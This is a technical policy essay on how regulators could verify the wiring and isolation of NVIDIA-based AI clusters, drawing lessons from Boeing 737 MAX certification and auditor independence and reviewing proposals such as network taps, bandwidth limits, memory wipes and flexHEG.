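The FAA had delegated most of the approval work for the plane to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the delay, but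 the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), focused more on how information had reached the FAA. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but different FAA groups received different pieces of information about it, so the agency struggled to recognize what the changes meant. In 2021 Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

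Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA had followed its procedures. People still argued about who was responsible, even though there was only one manufacturer. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including mistakes by the airline and a sensor that a Florida workshop had miscalibrated.

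Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the delegated engineers individually and give them advisers within the agency. It can't delegate decisions on critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that moves the controls without a pilot's command. The act also protects whistleblowers and penalizes managers who interfere with the delegated engineers.

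A regulator that relied on NVIDIA could copy several of these measures by approving the NVIDIA engineers who certify the code that lists neighbors, making NVIDIA disclose every change to that code, and giving those engineers a protected way to report pressure from sales staff. This would cost much less than replacing the switches in every cluster.

The comparison fails in several ways. The FAA had clear legal authority over aircraft design and decades of experience, while no agency certifies how a switch reports its neighbors. Airlines also want safe planes, whereas an operator with a secret connection would benefit from a switch that failed to list it. Plane crashes are also impossible to miss. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, and investigators had flight recorders to show what had gone wrong. A false topology record might never cause visible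 damage, so an error that delegation let through could remain in every NVIDIA switch for years.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Two sensors of the same type, like an NVIDIA card and an NVIDIA switch, protect better against random damage to one of them than against a design error they share.

### Auditors who check their own work

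Financial auditors have a conflict of interest closer to NVIDIA's, because the company they examine also pays them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from doing a client's bookkeeping or designing its financial software, since they would then be auditing their own work. The act also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created a board to inspect audit firms.

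A similar rule for AI clusters would bar a company that writes a switch's firmware from also running the service that verifies it. NVIDIA could keep publishing reference values, much as a company prepares its own accounts, but another organization would have to check the devices' reports. NVIDIA would still control the certificate chains, so the rule would address lenient checking but not false certificates.

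NVIDIA has taken a smaller, internal step. It announced that its board set up a three-director committee in November 2026 to oversee national security and export compliance, with help from outside experts. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and the chief executive. This could help compliance staff resist pressure from sales, but a regulator would still have only NVIDIA's account of what the compliance staff found.

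Auditors can check how much cash a company has by asking its bank, which keeps a separate record and has little reason to lie. A regulator would have no comparable source in an all-NVIDIA cluster.

### Punishing a company that everyone needs

Accounting also shows how a market with few suppliers can limit punishment. Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed after its conviction, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. When KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors accepted $456 million and agreed to defer the case. Many observers thought the fear of being left with only three firms had influenced them.

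Boeing has also avoided a conviction over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors agreed in 2021 to defer its case, said in 2024 that the company had broken the agreement, and in 2025 asked a judge to dismiss the case, which he did. A conviction could have complicated Boeing's contracts with the US military.

NVIDIA would be at least as hard to punish severely. A regulator that stopped accepting NVIDIA's certificates would lose its signed evidence about most of the world's AI computing capacity. Scott told Huang at the hearing that he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are," according to Hendrix. But Huang disclosed at the same hearing that President Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from the company in November. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance had also offered to have administration officials reassure the board about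 Huang's return. Those contacts show that the administration takes a close interest in who runs NVIDIA, but not that it would shield the company from a penalty.

The US government still has a lot of leverage, because it can refuse export licenses and change the rules on what NVIDIA may sell. One of the bills attached to the defense package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Other governments have less leverage. China could block the rest of NVIDIA's sales there, but Faisal puts those at only $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, or about 2% of revenue. China could also fine NVIDIA, and its competition inquiry may yet lead to that, but neither a fine nor a sales ban would let China inspect firmware in California.

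Smaller penalties are more believable. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 planes a month until Boeing improved its quality control. Boeing lost money, but airlines kept flying the planes they had. The regulator could similarly announce in advance that if a topology record turned out to be false, NVIDIA would pay for physical inspections of every affected cluster until outside reviewers approved corrected firmware. The clusters could keep running during the inspections, so the regulator could impose the penalty without shutting down the industry it oversees.

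## Monitoring the cables with equipment from other sources

A regulator could leave an all-NVIDIA cluster as it is, including its switches, and attach separate monitoring devices to the cables. NVIDIA would not design these devices, sign their firmware or hold their keys, so a fault in NVIDIA's equipment would be unlikely to affect the devices' records.

Network taps already do similar work outside AI. Deutsche Börse used 60 Arista devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. This example comes from a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a detailed plan for using taps on AI clusters.

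Cankaya's plan is meant for a treaty between rival governments, such as the United States and China, each of which assumes that the other can give orders to companies in its own country. The plan's main purpose is to check what work the chips did, for example whether they ran only approved models. Evidence about topology is a by-product, and it is narrower than a regulator might hope.

### Cankaya's design

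The plan requires "no single chain of trust." Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to rely on commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments." Ideally, a tap would consist of several simple devices that come from different supply chains and check each other's output. The only parts both sides would have to trust are optical components simple enough for both to inspect.

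The system would work like this, with the regulator as the verifier:

1. The two sides choose a group of servers and seal it off physically, so that data can enter and leave only through known cables.
2. On each of those cables, a passive splitter sends a copy of the light to a tap.
3. The tap computes hashes of groups of packets and sends the regulator only the hashes. It runs no software and doesn't interpret what the packets contain.
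4. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own records and confirms that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
5. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says what each part of the traffic was.
6. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random, and the operator enters the matching data into an isolated auditing environment in its own data center. The operator, the regulator and a third party each have a computer there that they trust. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and reruns the AI work.
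7. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short answer goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the environment and an investigation starts.

The splitters matter because they have no electronics that could contain a back door. A manufacturer makes the simplest kind by fusing the glass cores of two fibers, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope. Cankaya also wants the splitters to be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning.

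CIVET, a system for verifying nuclear warheads, is a precedent for showing inspectors a result without the data behind it. It analyzed radiation measurements on simple hardware that both sides could inspect and displayed only whether a warhead had passed.

Rerunning AI work takes fast chips, which could be NVIDIA's. To avoid trusting them, each side would use its own small device to send a GPU the inputs of a calculation but not the answer the operator claimed, so the GPU couldn't copy it. The device would then compare the GPU's answer with the operator's. NVIDIA's chips could therefore help check an NVIDIA cluster.

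Random checks keep the work manageable. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and the regulator checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With 300 checks, the regulator has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of its records. To have the same chance of catching one who falsified 0.1%, it needs 3,000 checks. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need no more checks than a cluster of 576 GPUs.

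A mismatch still wouldn't show whether the operator had cheated or a cosmic ray had flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate.

Rerunning the work could also provide some evidence of which chips worked together, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When several GPUs share a model, the way they divide the work determines the order in which they add their partial results, which can change the last digits of the output. Cankaya therefore has the operator record how it divided the work, so that the auditing computers can follow the same order. If an operator claimed that eight GPUs had shared a model when 72 had, the last digits of the rerun would probably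 not match the original output. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with an emulator not yet optimized for speed. Replay would also test only how the operator split the calculation, and the same split could run over many arrangements of cables.

### Hashing all traffic in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the boundary equipment more fully. Its "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world.

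Before hashing a packet, the gateway removes ways for the operator to hide a message in it. It rewrites the header fields that a sender can normally choose freely, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the rewritten fields need random values that neither side should control, so the operator and the regulator each commit to a number, reveal it only after both have committed, and combine the two. Both sides can then use splitters to check that the gateway inserted the agreed values.

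The hashes would need a lot of storage, but it would not be expensive. For a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes. The operator would then store 1,260 petabytes a year, and the regulator another 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of a data center that size. They consider this an upper limit, since operators could compress the data and the gateway could hash many packets at once.

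Nobody has built the complete device. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,600 times as much. The gap is less serious than it looks, because other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and fast hashing circuits also exist. Cankaya's team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

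They regard imperfect reruns as the largest remaining technical problem. The gateway can clean a packet's header but not the text a model has written, so the regulator must reproduce that text to confirm that it came from the declared work. A closer match leaves less room for anything undeclared. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a design on this principle, with each server isolated behind a device that records commitments to its encrypted traffic. In that design, too, neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

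### Isolation instead of a map

These taps and gateways go at the boundary of a cluster, mainly because the links inside carry far more data. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, the 576 GPUs in the eight-rack GB300 installation would send customers about 230 megabytes per second. Their ConnectX-8 cards can send 57.6 terabytes per second, or 250,000 times as much, and their NVLink connections can send nine times as much as the cards.

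Links between GPUs are also sensitive to delay. The gateway might hold a packet for 10 milliseconds, which a person using a chatbot wouldn't notice, but GPUs that exchange data within microseconds would spend most of their time waiting. The data would also be less informative than the prompts and answers on the boundary links, because links between GPUs mostly carry long lists of numbers that mean little without a record of the calculation. Inside a GB300 rack, an optical splitter can't copy the NVLink traffic because it travels as electrical signals over copper.

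Boundary taps can therefore support a claim that 576 GPUs exchanged no undeclared data with chips elsewhere. They can't show whether those GPUs form one cluster or eight. Someone also has to count the chips inside the boundary, either by inspecting them or by relying on NVIDIA's certificates.

Isolation may be enough to verify a limit on cluster size. If the limit were 1,000 chips, the regulator could assume that all 576 GPUs were connected and still conclude that the operator had complied. It would need a map of the wiring only if the boundary enclosed more chips than the limit allowed.

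Isolation would also help detect an operator who trains a model on eight racks but reports the readings from only one. At the rate above, the reported rack's 72 GPUs would send customers about 29 megabytes per second. If that rack had its own boundary, a single exchange of gradients for a trillion-parameter model would add as much outgoing traffic as 19 hours of normal use. But the operator would first have to unplug the 144 cables that connect the rack to the GPU network, or route them through taps. An operator with a legitimate reason to train across all eight racks couldn't accept that.

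Cankaya's paper similarly suggests that a boundary could enclose as little as a pod of a few hundred chips when a cluster only runs finished models. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, unless the taps could also handle the fast links inside.

Taps on those inside links are possible in principle, at least where the links are optical. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping them would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center if the taps examined only random samples of the traffic. Taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01%. The splitter in an optical tap diverts some of the light, and nobody yet knows whether the fastest links would still work reliably with what remains. Amodo Design, an engineering company that builds verification prototypes, is investigating this.

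If inspectors put a splitter on each of the 2,304 scale-out cables in the eight-rack installation, they would have a map of how those cables are connected. Much of the map would come from fitting the splitters, because inspectors would have to trace every cable to know what they were tapping. The splitters would then continue to monitor those cables after the inspectors left. The map would still omit the 10,368 NVLink connections.

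### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

A regulator could also measure how much data crosses a link without inspecting its contents. Interconnect limits use this approach to try to block training but not ordinary use of a model. They build on the fixed sets that Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues proposed in 2024.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small prototype. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them with a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server read its network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert if the traffic was too high.

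| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Training (two language models) | 2–3 GB per second |
| Answering text prompts | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB per second |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as answering text prompts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, so the monitor still detected the training.

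The limit can either trigger an alarm or restrict the traffic. If equipment had held the link to 1 megabyte per second, the 10 terabytes from the ordinary training run would have taken almost four months to transfer.

Loading a model is an exception. Llama 2 70B, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used for the text prompts, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would take 39 hours to cross the restricted link. They suggest allowing occasional bursts, or having a server that the regulator trusts check the model and then send it at full speed.

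The limit would also have to suit the size of the group. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, they estimate that training requires roughly 100 gigabytes per second between groups, while ordinary use requires about 1.4 megabytes per second for a group of 72 GPUs, the size of a full GB300 rack. Ordinary use of a full rack might therefore exceed the prototype's limit, but a higher limit could still be far below what training requires.

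Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that such restrictions would make training at least 350 times less efficient, even with methods designed for slow networks. The company develops verification technology and based its estimate on a model of likely training methods, so I would treat the figure as a rough guide. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that reinforcement learning (training a model on attempts it generates itself) and methods that adjust only a small part of a model may send much less data than the training they tested, but they leave those cases to later research.

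They call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls both the program that takes the readings and the servers it runs on. It therefore gives a regulator no reason to trust readings that an operator submits. The prototype tested whether traffic levels distinguish training from ordinary use, and it gives good evidence that they do for small models on two servers.

A similar program on an NVIDIA GB300 tray would read counters from NVIDIA's network cards, so its results would depend on NVIDIA as well as the operator. A regulator who wanted a separate source would have to measure the traffic with another company's device, either on the cable or at the edge of the tray.

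A bandwidth limit also reveals only part of a cluster's topology. It can show that two groups of chips have no fast link between them, which may be the main thing a regulator wants to know, but it doesn't identify the chips in either group.

### Amodo's prototypes

Amodo has tried moving the limit out of the server's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that its 2026 prototype limits the bandwidth of each compute tray with DPUs, but they don't say whose. They could be NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs or AMD's, for example. Either could show that the method works, but they would differ in value as independent evidence.

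If the DPU is NVIDIA's, the regulator could write the program that enforces the limit and isolate it from the server's software. NVIDIA's firmware would still run beneath that program, so the limit and the GPUs behind it could fail together. With another company's DPU, the regulator would depend on that company instead.

Using the BlueField-3 DPU already in each GB300 tray would be cheapest, since the operator wouldn't have to buy anything. But limiting only the DPU would not restrict the tray's four ConnectX-8 cards, which carry the traffic between GPUs, so the operator would have to disconnect those cards or the regulator would have to limit them too.

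Amodo has also tested a method, explained in its *Memory Wipes*, for checking a computer's memory without trusting the manufacturer's signature. The regulator sends the computer a starting number, from which the computer calculates enough data to fill its memory. The regulator then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to look up the right value but too short to recalculate it. Correct replies within that time show that the data fills the memory and that nothing else is stored there.

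Amodo estimates from tests on equipment with H200 GPUs that wiping a GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes, or over 24 hours if the wipe includes the disks. Wiping every tray at once would let the regulator start with an isolated group of chips that holds no undeclared models or data from earlier work.

A more precise version of the test might provide evidence about topology. Cankaya notes that a server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but needs 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. A device close to the server could in principle use that difference to tell whether data is stored in that server or elsewhere. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this across servers.

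### A guarantee processor beside each chip

Another proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG), would put a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. This processor would monitor how the chip was used and check that use against rules the parties had agreed on. Its hardware and software would be open source, so the parties could study the design. They could also update the rules later without replacing the hardware.

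FlexHEG could produce a much better map of the wiring than boundary taps. If each GPU's guarantee processor sat on all of that GPU's links, it could sign a list of the GPU's neighbors and measure the bandwidth of each connection. Together, the 576 processors in the eight-rack installation could map NVLink as well as the scale-out fabric.

NVLink is so fast that a processor small enough to study thoroughly would struggle to keep up with it. The processor could read the GPU's own link counters instead, but then the evidence would again come from NVIDIA. As a compromise, simple circuits on each link could detect the connection and measure its speed without reading the data.

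NVIDIA would also have to cooperate, because the guarantee processor must sit on a board or in a package that NVIDIA designs. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that changes to the chip itself take more than two years, so when it was written, the earliest generation that could include them was Feynman, due in 2028. Adding a small controller to a circuit board could take only a few months. Such a controller could hold keys and sign readings, but it wouldn't automatically have access to the fast links.

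An open design would not remove the need to trust whoever manufactures the processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They chose splitters and separately trusted computers partly to avoid this problem.

### Cost, inspections and remaining trust

The designs leave a regulator dependent on different people and companies:

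| Design | What it can show about topology | Whom the regulator still relies on | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary taps | Whether a group of chips is isolated | Inspectors and guards, makers of the regulator's own devices | Detailed plan using mostly existing parts |
| Bandwidth limit in server software | Whether fast traffic passes between servers | The operator and the network card's maker | Tested on four GPUs |
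| Bandwidth limit in a DPU | The most data a tray can exchange through the DPU | The DPU's maker and whoever checks the cabling | Prototype |
| FlexHEG | Potentially every link from each chip | Makers of the processor and its enclosure | Proposal |

Cankaya's cost target is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. At $30,000 each, the 576 GPUs in the eight-rack installation cost about $17 million, so the target would be $1.7 million or, ideally, $170,000, which taps at the boundary should easily meet.

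The auditing environment is harder to afford at a small site. Cankaya thinks it might need as few as three racks. If each cost as much as a GB300 rack, they would add 38% to the cost of eight racks but 0.2% to the cost of the nearly 1,400 racks in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Several small sites could share one environment, but the operators would then have to send confidential data out of their buildings, which Cankaya's design otherwise avoids.

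The software limit is far cheaper. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect setup to take an engineering team only a couple of person-weeks and require no new hardware. It might be a sensible start for a company that wants to make a voluntary statement about its own chips.

The boundary design relies heavily on people. They must constantly monitor the outside of the building, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters, and inspectors must examine random samples of the optical parts. A government might accept this in its rival's data centers under a treaty, but it would be a lot to ask of every cloud company under an ordinary domestic rule.

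If inspectors are already on site, they should also check the cables directly. Suppose 23 of the 2,304 scale-out cables, or 1%, did not match the operator's declared plan. Inspectors who traced 300 cables at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. They would need to pick the cables from the ports on the equipment, not from the operator's list, because an undeclared cable wouldn't be on the list. This check would cost little, wouldn't depend on NVIDIA's firmware, and would provide the wiring evidence that boundary taps don't. The evidence would be out of date as soon as someone moved a cable, so cameras or seals on the racks would be useful between visits.

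A regulator that used taps would still depend on some chip companies. A tap needs a processor that turns the light in a fast fiber into bits, and Broadcom and Marvell supply most of those. The hashing would probably run on FPGAs, and AMD and Altera make most of the powerful ones. A regulator could use different suppliers for its duplicate taps, but all four are American, so a Chinese regulator would probably want Chinese parts in at least one of the taps. Arista taps also wouldn't be a good choice for a cluster with Arista switches, unless the regulator had another source of evidence.

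A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's paper, objected that the system can't monitor data centers the regulator doesn't know about. The reply agreed and said that finding them was outside the scope of the design. A regulator would need other methods to find them, such as tracking chip sales or looking for large users of electricity.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Like Cankaya's, its plan uses narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data center and a separate facility that both sides have verified. Most of the parts are available, but *If you can't trust then verify* repeats Cankaya's warning that the system is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

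Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports Amodo's view that testing by people who are trying to defeat the equipment is among the least developed parts of the field. It announces an 18-month project in which one team builds a monitored system and another attacks it. The system is meant to detect, among other things, network traffic above an approved limit. In the first configuration, an FPGA on a separate management card starts before the server and checks the firmware of the server's components. A regulator interested in wiring could ask that the system also detect moved cables.
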